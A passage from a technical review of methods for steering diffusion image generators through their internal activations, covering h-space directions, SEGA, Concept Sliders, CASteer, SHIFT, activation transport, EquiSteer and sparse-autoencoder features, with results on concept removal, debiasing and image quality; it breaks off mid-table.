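Haas and colleagues looked for meaningful directions in h-space without specifying them in advance. They generated many faces, stored the innermost activations, and ran principal component analysis separately at each denoising step, much as GANSpace had done for StyleGAN. The leading components included pose, gender, age and smile. As a control, they tried random directions of the same length, which had little effect at small strengths and ruined the picture at large ones.

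Principal components describe variation across many images and mostly miss local changes, such as closing the eyes. To find directions for such edits, Haas and colleagues computed which small changes to a single picture's activations $h_t$ would alter the predicted noise most. These directions are the leading right singular vectors of the Jacobian $J_t = \partial\hat\epsilon/\partial h_t$, which describes how each output number changes with each number in $h_t$. The full matrix is too large to compute, so they repeatedly multiplied random vectors by $J_t^{\top}J_t$, which turns them towards the directions with the largest effect. This produced vectors that opened the mouth or raised the eyebrows and also worked on other faces, but a person still had to look at each result and name it.

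They also computed mean-difference vectors from generated faces that a classifier had scored for each attribute. In h-space a smile vector settled after a few examples, while the same calculation on $x_T$ needed more than 200. Many of these vectors were entangled, and Haas and colleagues applied the projection that InterFaceGAN had used. They edited 100 faces, repeated this with 10 seeds, and used CLIP to measure the average change in each attribute:

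| Vector added | Smile | Glasses | Age | Gender | Hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses, original | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Glasses, after projection | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Hat, original | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Hat, after projection | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.44 |

The original glasses vector changed age and gender about twice as much as it changed glasses. Projection removed most of these side effects, but it also made the vector change hats almost as much as glasses. CLIP may not distinguish the two reliably, or the projected vector may really add headwear, and average scores aren't enough to tell which. The hat vector had much weaker side effects. The principal components were harder to interpret for churches and bedrooms, whose pictures vary more than portraits.

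Haas and colleagues swapped the h-space activations of two images at every denoising step while keeping each image's own noise. Gender and other high-level content switched between the images, but the backgrounds did not. The U-Net's skip connections carry information past h-space, its innermost layer, so a vector added there has limited influence on the background.

### Park and colleagues: directions that change with the picture

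Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, went back to the noisy picture $x_t$ and used h-space to measure distances in it. Two noisy pictures count as far apart if their innermost activations differ a lot. For a small change $v$ to $x_t$, the activations change by $Jv$, where $J = \partial h/\partial x_t$, and the length of the change becomes

$$\|v\|^2_{\mathrm{pb}} = v^{\top}J^{\top}J\,v.$$

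For a given $\|v\|$, the directions that make this quantity largest produce the largest changes in h-space. Haas and colleagues instead looked for changes in h-space with the largest effect on the output.

Park and colleagues then edited the picture at a single denoising step. Adding $v$ directly sometimes left noise in the result, so they added the change that $v$ causes in the network's prediction:

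$$\tilde x_t = x_t + \gamma\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t + v) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)].$$

Edits at the first step changed age or species, while edits somewhat later, at $0.6T$, changed facial expression or nose colour. The evidence that the edits worked is again example pictures, which people labelled by eye.

Their geometric measurements are better evidence of whether a fixed vector can work. For each of 15 pictures, they computed the leading directions in h-space, then measured the angles between the subspaces these directions span. The subspaces were most alike at the first step and grew less alike as denoising went on. Projecting an edit's h-space direction from one picture onto another picture's subspace transferred the edit well at the first step but gave poor results at $0.6T$. An earlier paper from the same line of work, *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion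 Models* (2023), had emphasised that different samples share directions. In the later measurements, this held mainly at the early steps.

The subspaces also varied more from step to step in a model trained on ImageNet than in one trained on faces, so portraits were a favourable case for Kwon and colleagues' finding that one vector could serve all steps. In Stable Diffusion, the directions also depended on the prompt, and some edits changed the image abruptly. Attributes were still entangled. Adding a beard to a woman turned her into a man, which Park and colleagues attribute to the training photographs.

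### Li and colleagues: vectors from a missing word

Unsupervised searches may never turn up the concept somebody needs. Li, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, found a vector for a chosen concept without a classifier or CLIP. For "female", they did the following in Stable Diffusion 1.4:

1. Generate 1,000 images from a prompt such as "a photo of a woman".
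2. Add noise to them, and have the frozen model predict that noise from the prompt "a photo of a person".
3. Add a vector $c$ to the innermost activations, and adjust it to reduce the prediction error.

In symbols, with $x_t^+$ for a noisy image and $y^-$ for the prompt without the concept,

$$c^* = \arg\min_c\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^+, t, y^-, c)\big\|^2.$$

The images show women, but the shortened prompt does not mention them, so $c$ reduces the error by adding the missing concept. $c$ is a steering vector in the strict sense because it is the same for every image and step. Unlike a mean-difference vector, it is chosen for its effect on the model's output.

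To balance the sexes in pictures of doctors or secretaries, Li and colleagues added the male or the female vector with equal probability. The vectors had been trained only on "person". The test covered 36 professions, with five prompts each and 150 images per profession, which was many more prompts than earlier work had used. Their imbalance score is 0 for an even split and 1 if every image shows the same sex. The vectors lowered it from 0.68 to 0.17, where 0.68 is equivalent to an 84:16 split. When the word "successful" was added to the prompts, the vectors lowered the score from 0.70 to 0.23, while UCE, a method that edits the model's weights, reached only 0.52. The score measures only how even the split is, not how often the vectors produce the intended sex. If both vectors failed on 30% of pictures, the failures would cancel out and the split would still look even.

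For safety, Li and colleagues learned a vector for "anti-sexual" from images made with "sexual" as a negative prompt, and did the same for violence. Learning a vector for the unwanted concept and subtracting it worked less well, so reversing a direction, as Kwon and colleagues had done with smiles, does not work equally well for every concept. The safety vectors reduced the share of inappropriate images from 41% to 27% on I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce them. On ordinary captions, FID rose from 14.09 to 15.98, a small loss of quality. Vectors for vaguer concepts like "hate" improved safety further but damaged the images more, and Li and colleagues left them out.

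### SEGA: steering the noise prediction

*SEGA* (2023) steers the predicted noise itself, which Kwon and colleagues had considered unsuitable. At each step the model makes a third prediction, $\epsilon_e$, from a short description of the edit such as "glasses". The sampler adds a term to classifier-free guidance:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + w\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing) + s\,m \odot (\epsilon_e - \epsilon_\varnothing).$$

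The mask $m$ is 1 where $\epsilon_e$ and $\epsilon_\varnothing$ differ most and 0 elsewhere, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $s$ sets the strength. Keeping the top 1–5% of entries is usually enough, although a change of style needs about 10%. The edit can start after a few steps to preserve the layout, and a momentum term strengthens changes that persist from step to step. Reversing the sign of the edit removes a concept.

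SEGA needs no training and works with any model that uses classifier-free guidance, but it computes a new direction for each image at each denoising step. A stored "glasses" direction worked with other prompts only when the random seed was the same, so it is much less reusable than a vector in h-space.

*SEGA* came closer to measuring a success rate than any of the h-space papers. It generated 250 faces and asked people whether each of ten attributes was present after the edit. In cases where most raters agreed, the edit had worked 95.0% of the time, ranging from 82.1% for baldness to 100% for glasses. When four edits were applied at once, all four succeeded in 90.7% of images for one combination and 75.6% for another. Every face came from the same prompt, "an image of the face of a random person". On a more varied set of tasks, the overall success rate was 72.7%, and for removing objects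 it was 30%. The results are still strong evidence that changing the noise prediction can produce semantic edits.

### Concept Sliders: one small adapter per concept

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, train a low-rank adapter for each concept. The network's weights become $W + \alpha\,\Delta W$, and the user sets $\alpha$ when generating. To make a slider for age, they train the adapted model's prediction for "person" to match

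$$\epsilon(x, c) + \eta \sum_{p}\big[\epsilon(x, (c_+, p)) - \epsilon(x, (c_-, p))\big],$$

where every $\epsilon$ comes from the original model, $c$ is "person", $c_+$ and $c_-$ describe an old and a young person, and $\eta$ is a fixed strength. The sum runs over attributes $p$ that should not change, such as different races. Each old–young pair shares the same $p$, so the difference contains less of it, much as White's balanced photographs removed gender from the smile vector.

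Pairs of images can define a concept that is hard to describe in words. The adapter learns to reconstruct one image of each pair at negative strength and the other at positive strength. Gandikota and colleagues used this method to transfer StyleGAN channels, including one that controls the distance between the eyes, to Stable Diffusion XL. During generation, they leave the adapter off for the early steps to preserve the image's layout.

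The Concept Sliders paper compared its sliders with Prompt-to-Prompt, which edits a picture by changing its prompt and reusing its cross-attention weights. On 2,500 images, the age slider raised the CLIP score for the requested change by 3.93, against 1.10 for Prompt-to-Prompt. It also changed the pictures less, scoring 0.06 against 0.15 on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference. The age slider altered race or gender in 10% of images, compared with 36% when it was trained without protecting those attributes. These figures come from a single slider strength, and the two methods changed the pictures by different amounts. A 2026 evaluation compared Concept Sliders with other methods when each changed the images by the same amount.

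Two studies asked people to judge image quality. Raters found distorted hands in 62% of 150 ordinary images and in 22% of images made with a "fix hands" slider. In 80% of 250 pairs, raters found the image made with a general "repair" slider more realistic, but moving that slider the opposite way improved FID. This is a reason not to rely on FID alone to measure side effects.

*FreeSliders* (2025) uses Concept Sliders as a baseline, and *CASL* (2026) uses Asyrp as a baseline. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) still uses Asyrp's asymmetric process.

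### Missing measurements

None of these studies reported both how often a fixed activation vector produces its concept across many prompts and how much it damages those same pictures. Most of the h-space experiments used models that take no prompt. Gandikota and colleagues varied the prompts but reported average changes in CLIP score, which can hide a slider that works very well on some prompts and fails on others.

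No one compared how accurately a direction detects a concept with how reliably it produces one. White had suggested in 2016 using detection accuracy to judge how well a direction produces a concept, and the labels already used in the h-space papers would have allowed this test. The work was also limited to U-Nets. Diffusion transformers have no narrow innermost layer, and Park and colleagues left open whether transformer activations have a similar geometry.

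## 2024–2026: steering vectors computed from contrasting prompts

A text-to-image model can produce its own examples of a concept from a pair of prompts, one that includes the concept and one that leaves it out. Researchers first used such pairs to steer language models. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues ran a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. They then added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it wrote new text, a method they called activation addition.

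Haas and colleagues had computed similar differences in a diffusion model, but they needed a classifier to sort the generated faces, and they steered only the U-Net's innermost layer. From 2024, researchers applied the language-model method to image generators. They used contrasting prompts instead of a classifier to separate the examples, and they applied the vectors to many layers at once, including in diffusion transformers.

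### The recipe

Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025), in *CASteer*, compute and use a steering vector as follows:

1. Write $P$ pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "mud turtle, Van Gogh style" and "mud turtle".
2. Generate an image from each prompt, starting both prompts in a pair from the same random seed.
3. At each layer $\ell$ and denoising step $t$, record the activations and average them over the image positions. Pair $j$ gives $\bar h^{+}_{j,\ell,t}$ with the concept and $\bar h^{-}_{j,\ell,t}$ without it.
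4. Average the differences over the pairs: $d_{\ell,t} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_j \big(\bar h^{+}_{j,\ell,t} - \bar h^{-}_{j,\ell,t}\big)$.
5. Normalise the result to length 1: $v_{\ell,t} = d_{\ell,t} / \|d_{\ell,t}\|$.
6. While generating a new picture, replace each activation $h$ at that layer and step with $h + \alpha v_{\ell,t}$ to add the concept, or with $h - \alpha v_{\ell,t}$ to remove it.

The vectors for the cartoon dog Snoopy came from 50 pairs of prompts, such as "junco, with Snoopy" and "junco" (a bird), and more pairs brought little improvement. The vectors for nudity came from 210 pairs, which combine 15 descriptions of people with 14 settings. For Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), the vectors were computed on its one-step version, SDXL-Turbo, and used at all 30 steps of the full model. Computing them from 50 pairs took about seven minutes on one graphics card.

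Gaintseva and colleagues also tested what the vectors contain by replacing the whole output of each cross-attention layer with the vector, so that the prompt had no other influence on the picture. The vector for "hat" then produced only women and girls in hats. It was computed from pairs such as "a girl with a hat" and "a girl", and the subtraction should have cancelled the girl. Either the vector still contained some information about the girl, or the model generated a typical hat wearer without other guidance from the prompt.

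### CASteer: removing as much as is there

CASteer acts on the output of every cross-attention layer. Editing the prompt's embedding also changes these outputs, but only in a limited set of directions. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that, for small changes, the best edit of the outputs is at least as good as the best edit of the embedding. The proof does not cover mean-difference vectors, which may not be the best edit.

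Subtracting a fixed amount of the vector worked badly. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the CLIP score for "Snoopy" fell only from 78.5 to 76.3 at $\alpha = 1$ and to 72.7 at $\alpha = 2$. Increasing $\alpha$ further was unpromising because a nudity vector at $\alpha = 2$ already raised FID on ordinary captions from 14 to 55.

CASteer therefore subtracts an amount that depends on the activation. The dot product of an activation $h$ with the unit vector $v$ serves as a measure of how much of the concept that image position contains. In a picture of Snoopy it is high where Snoopy appears, and in a picture of another dog it is low everywhere. The removal rule is

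$$h' = h - \beta\,(v^{\top}h)\,v.$$

If $h = (3, 4)$ and $v = (1, 0)$, the dot product is 3. With $\beta = 1$, the result is $(0, 4)$, which has no component along $v$. With $\beta = 2$, the setting in the main experiments, the result is $(-3, 4)$, a mirror image of $h$ with the same length. Keeping the length constant makes the activation less likely to be out of distribution.

The mirror image ($\beta = 2$) also removes more nudity. On SDXL, $\beta = 1$ cut the number of exposed body parts that a detector found from 282 to 86, and $\beta = 2$ cut it to 27. One possible reason is that a zero dot product does not mean that the concept is absent. If activations from clothed people usually have a negative dot product with the nudity vector, setting the dot product to zero leaves some nudity behind.

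Where the dot product is already negative, the mirror image adds the concept, turning $(-3, 4)$ into $(3, 4)$. A variant with clipping leaves these positions unchanged. Clipping matters most at high strengths. On SANA, a diffusion transformer that still has cross-attention layers, raising $\beta$ from 2 to 4 increased the detections from 9 to 21 without clipping, while they stayed at 2 with clipping.

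On the I2P prompts, CASteer with clipping reduced detections in Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 646 to 7, compared with 18 for the next best method, SAeUron, which uses SAE features. On 30,000 ordinary captions, FID improved slightly, from 14.04 to 13.02, and the CLIP score fell from 31.34 to 31.09. The improvement was much smaller for seven kinds of inappropriate content together. An average of the seven vectors reduced the share of inappropriate images from 48.9% to 25.6%, close to the 27.0% for Receler, which trains small added modules.

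For Snoopy the results were more mixed. These are CLIP scores on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with FID measuring how far the pictures of Mickey Mouse moved from the originals:

| | Snoopy (lower is better) | Mickey (higher is better) | Change to Mickey (FID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 78.5 | 74.7 | – |
| CASteer with clipping | 48.5 | 70.4 | 89.6 |
| DoCo | 49.1 | 74.4 | 31.1 |
| SPM | 60.9 | 74.4 | 22.1 |

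DoCo, which fine-tunes the model, removed Snoopy almost as well as CASteer and changed Mickey far less. CASteer did better when a prompt described a character without naming it. When it used a Mickey vector on prompts such as "a mouse from Disneyland", raters judged that its picture contained less of Mickey than the picture from SPM, which trains small adapters, in 84% of comparisons, and they chose SPM's picture in 2%. DoCo also often failed on such prompts, though the evidence for this is a set of example pictures.

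The best layers to steer depend on the concept. Steering any single cross-attention layer of SDXL had almost no visible effect. Steering only the last 36 layers removed Van Gogh's style completely, according to a language model that judged the pictures. It also changed pictures in other artists' styles less than steering all the layers did. But it was much less effective at removing Snoopy, with a CLIP score of 57.2, compared with 48.7 for steering all the layers. Style may be easier to change in the later layers because it affects texture more than layout.

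Removing more than one concept increased the side effects. Gaintseva and colleagues made the vectors for Snoopy and nudity perpendicular to each other and applied both. Each removal still worked about as well as it had alone, but the FID of the Mickey pictures rose from about 90 to 111.

### SHIFT: the same recipe in diffusion transformers

Flux.1 has no separate cross-attention layer, so SHIFT, by Konovalova and colleagues, instead steers both forms in which the model receives the prompt. One is a sequence of 512 token vectors, which pass through 19 blocks alongside the image patches. SHIFT steers them in these blocks but not in the later blocks, which merge the text and image streams. The other is a single pooled vector from CLIP's text encoder, which adjusts the computation in every block.

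For the pooled vector, the steering vector is the average difference between prompts with and without the concept. For the token sequence, SHIFT skips the averaging over positions in step 3 of the recipe, which leaves 512 steering vectors per block, one for each position. The vector at a given position is the same whichever word is there. In a test at the attention outputs, these position-specific vectors reduced the CLIP score for Snoopy from 28.3 to 15.9, while averaging them into a single vector reduced it only to 22.8. They also changed pictures of Mickey somewhat more, with an FID of 112, compared with 100 for the single vector.

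SHIFT adds the field to a block's output, which is the block's input plus an update. If a concept changes the input by 2 and the update by 1, it changes the output by 3. Steering only the update would shift the output by 1. SHIFT steers the output itself, so it can apply the full shift of 3, which for a single pair of prompts reproduces the target activation exactly.

The strength varies with the prompt and with the current activations:

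$$\alpha = \gamma\,\eta\,c, \qquad \eta \approx \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is a base strength that the user sets. The factor $c$ is the cosine similarity between the prompt and the concept's name, limited to between 0 and 0.15. The probability $p$ is a linear classifier's estimate that the concept is present in the block's activations. The factor $\eta$ is 1 at $p = 0.5$ and 3 at $p = 0.75$. SHIFT then rescales each steered activation to its original length. Because the strength adapts, SHIFT mostly leaves unrelated prompts alone. The factor $c$ was zero on 44% to 77% of ordinary captions, depending on the kind of inappropriate content. Without the upper limit on $c$, removing nudity could remove the whole person.

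The results for nudity on I2P are below, together with CASteer's. The rival is the best other method in each comparison.

| Model | Method | Detections before | Detections after | Best rival | FID on captions | CLIP score on captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | CASteer | 646 | 7 | 18 (SAeUron) | 14.04 → 13.02 | 31.34 → 31.09 |
| SDXL | CASteer | 282 | 26 | – | 13.29 → 13.37 | 31.53 → 31.45 |
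| Flux.1 [schnell] | SHIFT | 612 | 105 | 342 (Concept Ablation) | 31.63 → 31.91 | 31.59 → 31.50 |
| Flux.1 [dev] | SHIFT | 605 | 156 | 173 (UCE) | 35.83 → 35.00 | 30.91 → 30.69 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | SHIFT | 267 | 29 | – | 28.29 → 27.60 | 31.76 → 31.74 |

The rows for different models are not directly comparable, and the two papers used different numbers of captions. For Flux.1 [dev], the table shows results for vectors that Konovalova and colleagues computed on the faster [schnell] version. Vectors computed on [dev] itself left almost the same number of detections, 152. SHIFT only narrowly beats UCE on [dev], but on [schnell] the best rival left three times as many detections as SHIFT.

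Only 72 of the 4,703 I2P prompts mention nudity in any form, so SHIFT does more than filter keywords. It also worked on phrases that identify Snoopy indirectly, lowering the CLIP score for Snoopy from 24.6 to 17.0 with "Charlie Brown's dog".

SHIFT reduced the share of images with inappropriate content, across seven categories, from 40.6% to 14.0%, while EraseAnything, a fine-tuning method, reduced it to 33.7%. The CLIP score on ordinary captions fell by 0.84, more than when SHIFT removed only nudity. SHIFT adds a separate field for each category, but six of the fields that Konovalova and colleagues compared are nearly parallel, with an average cosine of 0.89. Adding them therefore moves the activations mostly along one shared "unsafe" direction.

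### Why one vector can serve every step

Konovalova and colleagues compute their field at the first denoising step and reuse it at all later steps. To test this, they removed Snoopy from the four-step model Flux.1 [schnell], where the original CLIP score was 28.0:

| Steps steered | CLIP score for Snoopy |
|---|---|
| All four, with a separate field for each | 18.7 |
| All four, with the first step's field | 18.7 |
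| First two only | 18.8 |
| Last two only | 26.5 |

Using only the first field did as well as using all four, because steering the last two steps has little effect. Steering those steps gave the same score, 26.5, as steering the pooled vector alone. By then, the image patches have already taken in most of the information they use from the prompt tokens. Konovalova and colleagues also measured the fields directly and found that they became less alike at later steps, which suggests that the concept's direction changes during denoising.

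CASteer gives similar results in a U-Net. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the first step's vectors at every step left 10 nudity detections, compared with 7 when each step had its own vectors. Both tests applied vectors where the text prompt feeds into the image, so they do not show that one vector would work at every step if added to the image patches.

### Small objects and the cost to the picture

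Glasses, hats and smiles are a harder test, because a good removal should change only a small part of the picture. Two annotators, who did not know which images SHIFT had steered, judged 120 images for each concept. At the highest steering strength tested, the share of images with glasses fell from 93% to 52%, with hats from 90% to 48%, and with smiles from 72% to 47%.

The rest of the picture changed considerably. Konovalova and colleagues compared the areas outside the object with the same areas in the unsteered image:

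| Base strength $\gamma$ | Object still present | Change outside the object (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79.5% | 0.27 |
| 20 | 72.1% | 0.42 |
| 30 | 49.1% | 0.54 |

Even at the weakest setting, the surroundings changed noticeably, while most of the objects remained. FID and CLIP scores on ordinary captions would not show this, because SHIFT hardly intervenes on those prompts. They show that the method leaves unrelated requests alone, which is useful for a safety filter. The measurements in this table are needed to judge whether SHIFT can remove the hat from a photograph and keep the rest the same.

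### Adding and replacing concepts

All the scores so far measure removal, which is easier than addition. To add a concept, the user has to decide how much of the vector to add, whereas in removal the activation indicates how much to take away. Addition also has to produce one particular thing somewhere that it fits, while almost anything may replace a removed concept. Bau and colleagues met the same difficulty when they inserted doors into GAN images of churches.

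Gaintseva and colleagues use a fixed $\alpha$ to add a concept, but the best value differs between concepts. Their examples add apples, hats, clothes and happiness to SDXL images.

To replace an apple with a pear, the method computes a vector from pairs of prompts such as "a girl with an apple" and "a girl with a pear", then applies the mirror-image rule. A position with three units of "apple rather than pear" ends up with minus three, which means three units of pear. Some replacements need $\beta$ above 2. Examples include replacing cats with giraffes, caterpillars with butterflies, and Snoopy with Winnie-the-Pooh.

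Konovalova and colleagues likewise use SHIFT to add smiles, turn women into men and make old people young. These examples show that the same vectors can add concepts as well as remove them, but neither paper reports how often an addition or a replacement succeeds, or how much it changes the rest of the picture. The success rates for removal don't measure how often addition works.

### Activation transport

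Adding a constant vector shifts every activation by the same amount, even when the concept also changes their spread. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodriguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) replaces the addition with a map from one distribution of activations to another.

Their main method treats each number in an activation separately. It sorts the values from prompts without the concept, $a_1 \le a_2 \le \dots$, and those from prompts with it, $b_1 \le b_2 \le \dots$, and matches the smallest with the smallest, the second with the second, and so on. This matching moves the values by the smallest total squared distance, which is the problem that optimal transport theory studies. A straight line then summarises the matches:

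$$T(a) = \omega a + \kappa, \qquad (\omega, \kappa) = \arg\min \sum_i (\omega a_i + \kappa - b_i)^2.$$

Suppose one activation takes the values 1, 2 and 3 without the concept and 4, 6 and 8 with it. Activation addition adds the average difference, 4, which gives 5, 6 and 7. These values have the right average but are too close together. The fitted line, $T(a) = 2a + 2$, gives 4, 6 and 8. Activation addition is the special case where the concept shifts the values without spreading them, so the slope $\omega$ is 1 and the map only adds the average difference.

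The strength $\lambda$ sets how far each value moves towards its target:

$$a' = (1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\,T(a).$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the value is unchanged, and at $\lambda = 1$ it reaches the target distribution. The strength $\lambda$ therefore has a natural scale for every concept, whereas a suitable $\alpha$ depends on the typical length of the activations. Rodriguez and colleagues also fit the maps in layer order, applying the earlier maps first so that each new map accounts for their changes.

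They used the method on SDXL and Flux.1 [schnell] to add styles gradually and to leave out an object named in the prompt as absent, which image models tend to draw anyway. One limitation is that matching each number separately ignores how the numbers vary together, so two numbers could each have the right distribution and still form a combination that the model never produces.

### EquiSteer: balancing a set of images

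*EquiSteer* provides better evidence that a vector can introduce an attribute, because it counts the results over thousands of images. It aims to correct stereotypes, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 almost always drawing nurses as women and technicians as men. As in Li and colleagues' method, EquiSteer picks an attribute at random for each image, such as "male" or "female", but it steers the cross-attention outputs instead of h-space.

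Simple addition had two problems. It could override a prompt that asked for a male nurse, and it could mix the new attribute with one already present in the activations. EquiSteer therefore works in three stages:

1. **Check the prompt.** At the first denoising step and one chosen layer, take the largest dot product between any image position and each attribute's vector. If it exceeds a threshold, the prompt has probably named an attribute, and the method leaves the image alone. The threshold lies halfway between the average for prompts that name the attribute and the average for prompts that do not.
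2. **Clear the activation.** Remove its components along all the attribute vectors by projection.
3. **Add the chosen attribute.** Set $\alpha$ to the average of the largest dot products seen at that layer and step when a prompt names the attribute.

The third stage sets how much to add. EquiSteer measures how strongly the model normally represents "male" when given a prompt for "a male doctor", and uses that amount.

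The test used 1,000 images per profession from "a photo of a nurse" and similar prompts, with CLIP as the judge:

| Share of images | Unsteered | EquiSteer | Li and colleagues' vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female CEOs | 3.0% | 48.3% | 44.5% |
| Female technicians | 0.7% | 37.5% | 34.7% |
| Male librarians | 19.4% | 47.3% | 17.4% |
| Male nurses | 0.7% | 43.2% | 0.4% |

These figures give a rough estimate of how often steering worked. About half of the nurse images received the male vector. If nearly all the others showed women, as they normally would, the male vector worked in about 86% of the images that received it. The same calculation gives about 75% for female technicians. Failures in the two directions are unlikely to cancel out here, because unsteered images almost never show a male nurse or a female technician.

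The h-space vectors of Li and colleagues added women to images of male-dominated professions but added hardly any men to images of female-dominated ones. An even gender ratio averaged over many professions could hide this difference.

Across eight professions, the average distance from an even split fell from 40 percentage points to 5. Image quality stayed almost the same, and the CLIP score on ordinary captions rose from 26.42 to 26.63. None of these figures measures how much an individual picture changed in ways other than the person's sex.

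*EquiSteer* also tested the stages separately. Addition alone left a gap of 16.5 points, and clearing the activation first reduced it to 9.5. But without the check on the prompt, only about 73% of images from prompts specifying a man showed one, compared with over 99% with the check.

The method worked less well for some other attributes and prompts. On SDXL, the gap for body type fell only from 32 to 22 points. On SANA, the gap for sex fell by about half when the prompt described more than one person, compared with about 80% for the standard prompt. The check covers the whole image, so it cannot treat two people in it differently.

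### Which layers settle what the prompt leaves open

The prompt "a photo of a person" does not specify a sex or an age, so the model determines both. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* looks for the layers where these attributes are easiest to predict from the activations. The method generates many images from the same open prompt and uses a classifier to label each finished image. It then trains a linear probe, a simple classifier, at each layer and denoising step to predict the label from the average activation. Pairs of contrasting prompts would not help, because adding "old" to a prompt specifies the age that the model would otherwise determine.

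In Stable Diffusion 1.5, probes were generally more accurate after self-attention layers, which pass information between image positions, than after cross-attention layers. This fits the task, because the prompt contains no information about the missing detail, and the model has to keep that detail consistent across image positions. Accuracy peaked near the middle of the U-Net.

The probe's weights serve as the steering vector, although they may not be the direction the model uses. The method steers only the two to four self-attention layers with the most accurate probes. Steering starts once the probes do clearly better than chance, with a strength chosen separately for each attribute.

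The paper scores balance as the distance between the actual shares and an even split, so 0 is best, and measures image quality by FID against photographs of faces:

| Method | Sex | Age | Race | FID for sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 | 120 |
| Kwon and colleagues' h-space edits | 0.408 | 0.682 | 0.524 | 166 |
| Li and colleagues' vectors | 0.305 | 0.052 | 0.175 | 129 |
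| DiffLens, which uses SAE features | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 | 113 |
| Probe vectors | 0.087 | 0.133 | 0.266 | 122 |

For sex, the probe vectors changed a split of about 90:10 to about 56:44. They improved the balance for all three attributes without raising FID much, though they did not give the best balance for any of them. Their images matched the prompts better than those of the other steering methods.

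A linear classifier's accuracy only partly predicts where steering will work. In SHIFT, a classifier perfectly separated prompts with and without Snoopy at all 19 blocks on a small held-out set, but steering the first seven blocks lowered the CLIP score from 28.0 to 21.7, while steering the last seven lowered it only to 26.2. Konovalova and colleagues also found that using the classifier's weights as the steering vector at the attention outputs removed less of Snoopy than using the average difference, with a score of 23.9 compared with 22.8. Researchers later outperformed such averages with vectors fitted to their effect on the image.

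Results for self-attention also conflict. Gaintseva and colleagues found that steering outside the cross-attention layers produced completely out-of-distribution images. They used vectors from contrasting prompts to remove a concept that the prompt had requested, whereas the probe vectors change a detail that the prompt left open, and do so in only a few layers. These differences could explain the conflict. Unspecified details can also be changed through cross-attention, as EquiSteer does with the sex of a nurse. No study has compared steering at self-attention and cross-attention on the same prompts with the same measure of side effects.

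## 2024–2025: steering with features learned by sparse autoencoders

A mean-difference vector controls only one concept, and someone has to write the prompts used to compute it. Researchers hoped to avoid this work with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which would learn thousands of features that could each provide a steering vector.

The use of SAEs is motivated by superposition, the idea that a network can represent many more concepts than an activation has numbers if the concepts' directions are nearly rather than exactly perpendicular and few concepts are present at once. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) cites a theorem on how many such directions fit. In $d$ dimensions, there are at least $\exp(d\varepsilon^2/8)$ vectors of length 1 whose dot products with each other do not exceed $\varepsilon$. For $d = 1280$, the size of the activations the paper studies, and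 $\varepsilon = 0.3$, this lower bound is about 1.8 million. Each number in the activation then contributes to many concepts, but an SAE might recover the concepts' directions.

The catalogue works only if a feature both tracks a concept and produces it when injected, and SAE training rewards neither directly.

### Features of an image embedding

The diffusion model Kandinsky 2.2 can generate a picture from a CLIP image embedding, a vector of 1,280 numbers that summarises another picture. In *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, Daujotas (2024) trained an SAE with 163,840 features on the embeddings of 1.4 million photographs. Only about 58,000 features ever became active. Some of these responded to golden retrievers, times of day or pairs of things, but many of the most active ones responded to image borders and compression artefacts.

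To edit a picture, Daujotas changed a feature's value, decoded the result and added back the part of the embedding that the SAE had not reconstructed. The SAE captured 88% of the variance in the embeddings, but leaving out the rest made the pictures worse.

Daujotas also previewed each feature's effect by injecting the feature into a standard template picture. A person judged that 88% of 200 random previews clearly showed the intervention. Features for text or fine compression artefacts often left the template almost unchanged. The language model Gemini then wrote a label for each feature, and a person rated 63% of 200 labels as good or great.

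Neither percentage measures how often a feature produces the thing it responds to. Gemini saw both the preview and the pictures that activated the feature most, so a good label could reflect what the feature produces as much as what it responds to. Daujotas reports that the two agree for many features but gives no count. The previews also injected each feature at 7.5 times its highest value in the training embeddings, and weaker injections may do less. Strong injections risk pushing the model out of distribution, and a reader who tried the public demo found that edits soon did so.

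### Four blocks of SDXL Turbo

Daujotas edited the input to a diffusion model, while Surkov and colleagues studied the internal layers of SDXL Turbo, the fast version of SDXL. The prompt enters its U-Net through 11 transformer blocks. They switched off each block in turn and selected the four that affected the pictures most. For each of the four, they recorded the block's update (its output minus its input) on 1.5 million captions and trained SAEs with 5,120 features on these updates. With ten features active at each position, the reconstructions captured 59% to 74% of the variance.

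To inject feature $i$, they add its decoder direction to the update $\Delta_p$ at image position $p$:

$$\Delta'_p = \Delta_p + A_p\,d_i.$$

The strength $A_p$ can differ between positions, and users of their app paint the region where it applies. Adding $d_i$ directly, instead of decoding an edited list of feature values, keeps the SAE's reconstruction errors out of the image.

To test whether a feature is recognisable, they drew ten pictures from the top 5% of those that activated it and averaged the CLIP similarity between pairs. Random pictures score 0.57 and pictures from the same prompt 0.89. To test its effect, they added ten times the feature's existing contribution and measured the average colour change per pixel, on a scale that ends at 765:

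| Block | Similarity of top pictures | Change where the feature is active | Change where it is inactive | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 0.76 | 128.9 | 105.6 | Composition |
| mid.0 | 0.70 | 59.9 | 29.8 | Unclear |
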